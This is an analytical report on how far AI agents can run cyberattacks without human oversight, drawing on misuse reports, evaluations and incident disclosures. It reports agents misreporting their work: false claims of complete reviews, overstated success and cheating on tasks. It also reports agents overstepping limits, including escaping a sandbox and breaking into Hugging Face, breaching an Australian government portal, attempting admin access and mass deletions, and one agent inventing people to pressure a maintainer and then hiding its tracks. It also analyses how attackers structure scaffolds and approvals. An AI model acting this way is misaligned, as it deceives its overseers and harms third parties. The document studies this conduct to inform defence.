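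About 55% of all the reports were misleading. Models that finished more reviews didn't report their unfinished ones more accurately. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of its 100 runs, more than any other model, but it claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. Claude Opus 5's reports were misleading in 59% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, and GPT-5.6 Luna's were misleading in 96%.

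These claims could hide failures. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. Similarly, an agent could tell a malicious user that it had searched all of a victim's records when it had skipped half. Checking the findings it reported would not reveal the skipped records.

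Similar errors are common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). It also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent that had to repair a database with missing tables changed the code and said the tables would now exist, but the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The developer found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

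The rates in the two studies aren't comparable with each other or with GTG-1002's, which Anthropic never measured. In the file reviews, an agent can easily skip work unnoticed, while a developer's report may contain dozens of statements, any of which can be wrong. Neither study involved attacks, but false reporting across twelve models and in ordinary use is hard to blame on a criminal's poorly built scaffold. Smyth and colleagues also note that Anthropic measures false claims of completion in its safety documents for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 list "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour it found in coding work.

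Weak evidence suggests that the problem is growing. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent departed from what its user wanted. Yang and colleagues add that this share has increased over time. The share could have increased because agents got better at avoiding other kinds of departure.

### How much a scaffold can contain

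A scaffold can catch many of these errors because the evidence is usually in the agent's own log. Smyth and colleagues needed only a program to work out which files an agent had opened, and a misuser's scaffold could do the same. Requiring the agents to divide the work among sub-agents led them to open more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

A second model can compare the report with the log to check claims that a simple count cannot settle. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 419 reports. It scored 93% on macro-F1, which averages scores for accurate and inaccurate reports, so a checker can't do well by approving everything. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers gave it the same report and log but only asked it to find unfaithful claims. Much of the improvement came from telling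 the model which kinds of misstatement to look for and making it compare each claim with the records.

This makes GTG-50029's approach plausible, though that depends on what the vetting agents could see. A model that reads only a confident summary may accept it as true. Yang and colleagues describe an AI system that was trained to predict the results of an agent's actions and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised the scores that another model gave the predictions, but didn't make them more accurate. Anthropic has also acknowledged, in a document that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its sub-agents' claims without verifying them. In an operation with several layers of agents, a false claim from the lowest layer could reach the operator appearing to have a second agent's approval.

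Logs also have limits. Yang and colleagues began with 395 disputed claims, but the records for 56 of them (about 14%) did not establish what state the work had been in. In those cases, the agent had already conceded the point. Even a complete log of a break-in would show which documents an agent copied, but not whether the people who ordered the theft already knew what was in them.

False reporting is therefore still a weakness of the models, and scaffolds limit it best when a finding, such as a stolen login, is useful only if it works. Criminals have automated the check of whether stolen logins open an account, so a person doing it by hand is now weak evidence that agents can't. Yet Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people were still heavily involved in reviewing results. They may mostly have been judging what the results were worth, or looking for what the agents had missed. How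 much a missed finding matters depends on the misuser. An extortionist whose agent overlooks a valuable database can move on to another victim, but a spy agency that wants one particular ministry's plans has good reason to have someone search what the agent passed over.

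## Repairing long runs and keeping agents on course

An agent that works alone for hours can get stuck or drift into work its operator never wanted. Someone then has to notice the problem and change the agent's instructions. An operator can make this kind of repair without pausing the work, whereas GTG-1002's work had to stop and wait for approvals.

The best example is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* calls it the most extensive case in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. AI workflows prepared and sent deceptive emails and monitored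 for victims. The human "engaged primarily to modify Claude Code skills", the reusable instructions that drove these workflows, when they needed refining.

Agents also monitored whether security products recognised the group's malicious software, and if one did, they changed and rebuilt the software until it went unrecognised. This repair is fairly easy to automate because agents can clearly tell whether a product still flags the software. Anthropic says attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", but it doesn't say how often the repairs worked. Scheduled jobs also renewed the group's stolen access and copied victims' files with no human involvement.

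Yet the same report says that a human made each targeting decision in GTG-20006, and that Claude carried out parts of the break-ins under the operator's direction. The remark about modifying skills comes right after the description of the email workflows, so it may apply only to them. The operator seems to have mainly modified skills in some parts of the operation and directed Claude's work in others.

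Anthropic doesn't describe the individual edits, so it's hard to tell what they show about the agents. If the operator rewrote a skill because the agent kept misapplying it, that was a failure by the agent, but the operator may instead have been responding to a change in the victims' defences or in what the sponsor wanted.

Repairing a small fault can also be worthwhile, because a corrected skill improves every later run, while an approval settles only one case. If an edit takes an hour and saves ten minutes per run, the operator recovers that hour after six runs. Someone who runs a workflow every day therefore has good reason to fix even minor faults by hand.

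### An operator who could not make repairs

Some misusers lack the skill to repair an agent's run when it goes wrong. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS found that the operator had used at least two commercial AI services. Its investigators could read the operator's notes and AI-written plans, which had been left on a publicly accessible server.

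The AI produced technically accurate commands, but the operator struggled when a victim's systems differed from the plan. The operator could not debug a failed attempt or improvise a new one, and the notes record repeated failures. When a victim was well defended, the operator moved on to an easier target.

This case is weak evidence about the limits of agents. In AWS's account, AI mostly wrote plans and tools for a person to use, so the person was at least partly responsible for the failures. Some failures also had no obvious repair, because the victims had already fixed the weaknesses the plan relied on.

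Moving on to another victim was probably also the cheapest option. If an attempt costs $5 and one victim in ten is easy, each success costs $50 on average, so spending $200 on a single difficult victim would be a waste. An espionage group like GTG-20006 has less freedom to switch victims.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand their victims' systems either. Anthropic reports that they gave the AI a general goal and let it examine the systems, write and run code, and keep trying until it finished. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They may have needed less skill than the operator in AWS's case because their agents, unlike a written plan, could see an error and respond to it.

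### Why length makes repair valuable

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent succeeds at each step 98% of the time, and any error ruins the run. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

If the task is split into five blocks of ten steps, each block succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. If a person catches every failed block and reruns it once, each block's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.183², or 96.65%. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.9665⁵, or about 84%.

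On average, the person orders fewer than one rerun per task, which adds about nine steps. Waiting until the end and rerunning the entire task after a failure would add about 32 steps on average, and the task would succeed only 60% of the time.

The 84% figure depends on perfect detection and on errors that don't repeat. The chance of finishing changes as follows when those assumptions fail:

| What happens after each block | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
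|---|---|
| Nobody checks it | 36% |
| A person catches every failure and reruns the block once | 84% |
| A person catches 80% of failures | 72% |
| A person catches 13.6% of failures | 41% |
| A person catches every failure, but half have a cause that also ruins the rerun | 56% |

Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A stalled agent is easier to notice than one bad command among fifty, so an operator who is only looking for stuck runs should catch a larger share of them. An agent that falsely reports success would be harder to catch.

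The last row shows why a mechanic edits the instructions instead of just restarting the agent. If every failure had a lasting cause, rerunning blocks would achieve nothing and the chance of finishing would stay at 36%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that many failures do repeat. On tasks that take a skilled human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting the agent can help with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those it fails every time.

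The simple model can also be too pessimistic. It treats every error as fatal, although agents often notice an error message and try something else. And if errors cluster in a few bad runs, more runs finish without errors than the model predicts.

### How long a task agents can finish

To calculate time horizons, METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the time a skilled human needs for each task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

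Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

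An operator who wants to leave an agent unattended should care more about the 80% column, though the agent still fails one in five tasks of that length. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. In METR's data it is roughly four to ten times as long. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant error rate predicts, probably because some short tasks are hard for agents and some long ones are easy.

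*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 98% success rate on METR's shortest tasks, which take a human up to four minutes. If longer tasks were chains of such steps and any error made the whole task fail, the model's success rate would fall to 50% after 34 steps, or at most 2.3 hours of human work. METR estimates that it falls to 50% on tasks that take a human 12 hours. Opus 4.6 must have recovered from many of its errors, or made most of them on a few difficult tasks.

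Newer models far exceed the figures in the table. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, and the earlier gap between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, these models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of about four to ten hours.

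The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method tried. But a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

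METR also has trouble deciding what counts as completing a task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number robust. In an earlier review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. If a malicious user left such an agent alone, it might satisfy the wording of its instructions without doing the job.

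Agents are weaker at tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. A mechanic needs similar judgement to decide whether a slow approach will eventually work or the agent should abandon it.

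### Attacks on practice networks

The closest laboratory comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and asks agents to break into them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by TechInformed, said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. It described agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were in an operation or failing to recover from simple errors. Results from AISI's ranges have since made that judgement out of date, at least for simulated networks.

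*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's two earlier ranges, a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In spring 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. The newest range, Zero Energy, is much better protected:

| Range | Design | Completed attempts | Active defenders |
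|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system; 7 steps | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 finished runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol: none | None |

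A small improvement at each step can produce a large one over a whole attack. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, completing 3 attempts in 10 would require a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and completing 6 in 10 would require 98.4%. AISI's study of the two earlier ranges found that performance also kept rising as models used more computing, with no sign of a plateau. A misuser with stolen API keys could therefore run agents for longer at someone else's expense and do fewer repairs by hand.

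AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models broke into the new range without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The operator in Amazon's case couldn't do this kind of work.

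Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't establish near-perfect reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

### What a live operation adds

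No security team was watching Zero Energy, so the agents could make noisy mistakes and try again. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the earlier ranges also lacked defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. On a real network, an alert may lead defenders to close the account the agent was using, and rerunning the failed block will not reopen it. The 84% in the worked example would then be too high, even if whoever repaired the run made no mistakes.

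A model can get better at breaking into networks without getting much better at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every network attack task in one set of short challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. None of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. Zero Energy was also hardened, but no one has shown that the two evaluators used the same standard.

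A live operation can also last for months, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day. Over months, logins expire, providers ban accounts and operators change their plans. Some misusers have built part of the tracking into the scaffold. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, saved its target lists, progress and standing instructions between sessions so that its agents could resume in the middle of a campaign. Saved notes can also carry a mistake into later sessions.

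METR defines success at the start of its tasks, whereas a spy agency may change its priorities halfway through. New instructions can push an agent off course. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra handles corrections better. An operator with an older model might have had to step in again to fix problems caused by the first correction.

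Real victims can be easier to break into than the test networks, though. The operator in Amazon's case got into hundreds of devices through weak passwords and could skip anyone with better protection. Zero Energy's agents had only one network to attack, and it was carefully secured.

Misusers may soon automate more repairs without using a closely monitored service. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model anyone can download performed similarly to a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new, better-secured ranges, although neither completed AISI's hardest range. A misuser who runs Kimi on private computers leaves no usage logs with an AI company, so reports like Anthropic's would not show how often a person had to step in.

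## Approving risky or irreversible steps

At an approval checkpoint, the agent could continue by itself, but the operator wants to decide whether it should. GTG-1002's operators required their approval before break-ins and before Claude entered especially sensitive systems. A mistake at these points may alert the victim's security team or permanently destroy something, and checking the result afterwards will not undo it.

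The decision has two parts. Someone has to estimate the chance, r, that the step will expose the operation, and someone has to decide how much exposure would cost, V. If the operator expects to gain G from the step, it is worth taking when

G > r × V.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a step would bring in $5,000 but has a 2% chance of exposing the operation. It is worth taking if exposure would cost less than $250,000. That makes it worthwhile for an extortionist who would lose $20,000 of preparation, but not for a spy agency that would lose access worth $1 million.

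Even an agent that estimated r perfectly would not know V unless the operator supplied it. The operator could do that once, in the agent's instructions, and would not then need to approve individual steps. An operator who keeps approving them may doubt the agent's estimate of r, or doubt that the agent will respect a limit. V may also keep changing. For example, a spy agency could have much more to lose if its government opened talks with the victim's government.

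GTG-1002's scaffold stopped at fixed points between stages. An operator could instead have the agent ask for approval only when it reaches a risky step, which takes much less human time than reviewing every action. If an attack involves 200 actions, five of them risky, and each review takes two minutes, reviewing everything takes almost seven hours, while reviewing only the risky actions takes ten minutes. But an agent that recognises only four of the five will take one risky step per attack without asking, or 30 across 30 targets.

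Agents can fail at risky or irreversible steps in three ways. An agent misjudges risk if it treats a dangerous step as safe. It exceeds its authority if it does something the operator has not permitted, even if it judges the risk correctly. It fails to ask if it goes ahead without checking when a person could have settled whether the step was safe or permitted. An operator might fix a failure to ask with one line of instructions, but an agent that misjudges risk won't apply that line at the right times.

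### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Once inside a victim's network, attackers often move from one machine to another, a step called lateral movement. GTG-1002's operators kept some control over this stage. Most misusers in Anthropic's study of banned accounts don't seem to have used Claude for it.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched its actions to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which gave them 13,873 observations. The median account had used Claude for 16 different techniques, mostly in preparation:

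| What the account used Claude for | Share of 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 56% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The 6.5% of accounts that used Claude to move through a network are a share of all the accounts, many of which may never have reached a network they could move through. If only 100 did, more than half of those used Claude to move through it, and if 600 did, the share was 9%. The 6.5% figure therefore doesn't show that misusers distrust AI with the dangerous part of an attack. The 56% who used Claude to collect data don't show that they trust it, either, because an attacker can take files from one machine without going any further, and a request for a program that collects files doesn't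 prove that anyone ran it.

Anthropic's bans may also have cut some operations short. If Anthropic closed an account while the user was still writing malicious software, nobody can know what that user would have delegated later.

Refusals could also explain part of the gap. But 560 accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, which Anthropic also forbids, so refusals could account for most of the gap only if Claude refused much more often during live attacks. It might, because defenders and attackers often ask for similar code, while commands sent to a victim's network may be harder to mistake for lawful work.

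Guru and colleagues needed a detailed record of each account's activity, so their choice of accounts could bias the figure in either direction. An attacker who directs Claude through a live network leaves a long record, so the sample may contain too many of these attackers. If attackers tend to switch to another company's model or to ordinary software for the live stage, the sample contains too few.

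The 6.5% also doesn't measure how much these users delegated. In its shorter summary of the study, Anthropic says the 54 accounts used AI to "assist with" lateral movement, which could include asking for advice and typing the commands by hand. The share that let Claude do the work by itself was probably lower.

During the year, malicious users moved slightly towards live operations. In the second half, their use of Claude to look up user accounts on victims' systems rose 8.9%, and their use of it to automate the removal of data rose 6.2%. Work on developing attack tools fell 12%. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle, and preparation dominated in both halves. But they also saw more attackers of low and medium skill using models in live operations.

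The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The score partly measures how much the model contributed to an attack, so the higher average doesn't show that using AI inside a network caused more harm.

We can't tell from these figures whether a misuser distrusted Claude, never got into a network or was banned early by Anthropic. To learn how agents behave at a risky step, we need cases where an agent reached one and could proceed without a person's approval.

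### Incidents in which nobody approved the step

Several such cases became public in 2026, all involving agents that AI companies or a government institute were running themselves:

| Where it happened | What people had asked for | What the agent or agents did | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Solve a test of hacking skill | Broke into another company to get the answers | The victim's security team |
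| OpenAI, June | Research medical spending | Broke into an Australian government portal | Nobody; OpenAI found it in a later review |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Solve a practice hacking challenge | Submitted malicious code to a real project and pressured its maintainer | The maintainer refused the code, and the institute ended the tests |
| Anthropic | Grant read-only access to billing records | Tried to grant full administrative control | An automated check |

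The most serious incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found a way out. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the test's answers and broke into its production systems to get them.

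People decided to let the tests continue, although nobody approved the break-in. OpenAI writes in its later technical report that in May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led staff to the same message board on 27 June, and they decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI investigated, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July, 23 days after its staff let it continue.

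The staff who made that decision used their checkpoint, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet know how significant the agents' messages were. A spy agency's operator who reads a short summary before approving a break-in could miss something important in the same way.

The agents clearly exceeded their authority by getting around the controls OpenAI had put in place to keep them off the internet. It is harder to say whether they misjudged the risk. Taking down a service with heavy traffic would be a serious blunder in a spy operation, but OpenAI had given these agents a test to solve, with no campaign to protect. The outage therefore doesn't show how careful they would be if an operator told them to avoid attention.

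OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. An earlier case, from May, shows how this can begin. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent could have reported the problem, but it kept looking for a way around the block and tried to attack an internal service.

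After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its products were safe, but a drop that large would be hard to explain if the models couldn't recognise the limits.

### An obstacle in Australia

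The break-in at the Australian portal began with a much more ordinary request, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, an internal OpenAI agent was doing this research on 19 June when it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. So it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it retrieved both public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file.

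No one stopped the agent at the time. By 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff there noticed the message the next afternoon.

OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. Smalley and Greig (2026) also report, in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records.

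This agent, too, exceeded its authority after hitting an obstacle, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. Its choice of a second target would also worry many misusers. If an espionage group's agent fails to get into one ministry and tries a neighbouring one on its own, it may alert a second security team and put the whole operation at risk. An operator who approves each target can prevent this, but so could a simple list of permitted targets enforced by the scaffold.

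### The maintainer who said no

The UK institute AISI gave agents open internet access when it compared two of its practice networks in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval.

The worst incident involved an agent using Claude Mythos 5. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Meanwhile, AISI's security team had noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

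Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, takes a little comfort from the agent's failure to persuade the maintainer. AISI is less reassured and writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The agent's attempt to cover its tracks suggests that it could recognise at least the danger of discovery. But it recognised this only after its own public request had drawn attention. A misuser would have wanted it to consider the risk before submitting the code.

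AISI's set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, telling it that the people online were real might have prevented the incident.

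Alspach mentions an earlier disclosure that Anthropic's models broke free of their constraints during hacking tests. Anthropic has described in more detail three actions that an automated check blocked during its staff's everyday work with Claude Code. In one, somebody asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

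The third case would have been the hardest to undo. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units of running software) and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. The check blocked the commands before they ran. As in the other two cases, Claude found a safer method or asked the user only after the check stopped it.

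### How often agents overstep

AI companies publish incidents because something went wrong, and they rarely report cases where an agent stopped to ask. AISI's report is more useful for estimating how often agents take unsanctioned actions because it also gives the number of runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

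Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would be high for an operation that a single mistake could ruin. If an agent overstepped in one run out of 35 and a campaign took 30 independent runs, the chance of at least one overstep would be 1 − (34/35)³⁰, or about 58%. One overstep in 35 runs is too little evidence to establish the true rate, though. The test conditions may also have affected it, since AISI's agents had open internet access, no filters against dangerous cyber work and, in some runs, faulty instructions.

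AISI also counted only breaches of its own limits. A criminal may welcome an agent picking up stray login details, as long as nobody notices. Criminals need to know whether an agent will keep to the limits they set, and AISI's figures don't measure that.

### How lawful users approve and interrupt agents

Lawful users also choose between approving steps and letting the agent run. As they gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, the interruption rate is 5% for people with about ten sessions and around 9% for experienced users. Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

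Letting an agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong suits ordinary programming, where people can reverse most mistakes. It works badly when one step can alert a victim, because the person then steps in too late. A malicious user who is used to working this way might still want to approve a break-in before the agent attempts it.

ai-agent-economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. Agents can therefore ask questions when a person is there to answer. The agents in OpenAI's and AISI's tests were working autonomously, probably with nobody there to answer questions, which may be one reason they kept going.

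An agent that asks often may still fail to ask at the right moment. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The stakes were small, but asking the user first would have prevented the harm.

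Many people would rather not answer approval prompts. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used a setting that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again", and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy people give them "deployment overhang". The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies sell AI products, so they have a commercial interest in making this case.

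Manual approval may not even protect the users who choose it. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and the sessions were not a random sample, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

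In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers and an automated check judged the same dangerous commands. For routine commands, a tired human added almost nothing to a good automated check. The testers caught only six commands that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These results suggest that AI can recognise many dangerous steps when judging them is its only job. When OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, it similarly found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions the agents had taken. In those cases, the agents probably had less trouble recognising danger than stopping because of it.

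Misusers might in principle be able to hand some approvals to a second agent. They couldn't rely on Anthropic's check, because it targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, which covers much of what an intruder does. A reviewing agent of their own would also have to judge whether a victim's defenders will notice a step, which depends on alarms it can't see. A human operator usually can't see them either, but does know how much the operation could lose and still continue.

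Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though the automated check does better in its own figures. GTG-1002's operators divided the work in much the same way. They left most commands to Claude but personally approved a few steps where a mistake could have ended the campaign.

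## Choosing targets and turning results into money

Before anyone approves a break-in, someone has to choose the victim, and afterwards someone has to turn the stolen data or access into money or intelligence. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people were "still heavily involved" in both tasks and in reviewing results, which doesn't rule out substantial help from the model. Anthropic didn't explain why. It may be that agents choose badly, or that they choose well by a standard different from the operator's.

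A formula helps separate these explanations. A target is worth s × v − c, where s is the chance that an attack succeeds, v is what success would be worth to the operator, and c is the cost of the attempt. An agent can estimate s and c by examining the target's systems, but v depends on what the operator wants.

Suppose one organisation has a 30% chance of yielding something and another has a 10% chance, and both take the same effort to attack. An agent with no further instructions would pick the first. But if success against the second is worth five times as much to the operator, the second is the better target, because 0.1 × 5 is more than 0.3 × 1. An operator who overrules the agent here is supplying information it didn't have. If the agent already had that information and still picked the first, its judgement would be at fault.

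### Targets that depend on the operator's aims

For a spy agency, v depends on what its government wants to know. GTG-20006, the Russian operation in which a human made each targeting decision, kept returning to Ukrainian officials and makers of drone parts. Anthropic reports that the operation stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. A thief looking for quick money would probably have ignored the kit.

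GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, automated more of its target selection. People picked the kinds of organisation to look at, agents searched for those organisations' exposed systems, and each round of findings added new targets to the next search. Agents could evidently extend a list of targets once somebody had decided what kinds of organisation belonged on it. The group aimed these workflows at organisations around the world but limited its own hands-on work to victims in China.

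Criminals can have unusual aims too. GTG-50020 stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it from the victim or from buyers. The same person then began targeting AI companies, with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen approaches failed. An agent that knew only that its operator wanted money might have kept targeting hotels and payment firms.

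### The model that helped to set ransoms

The goal of making money is easier to write into an agent's standing instructions than a government's intelligence needs, and one cybercriminal wrote such instructions in 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the operation, GTG-2002, which used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

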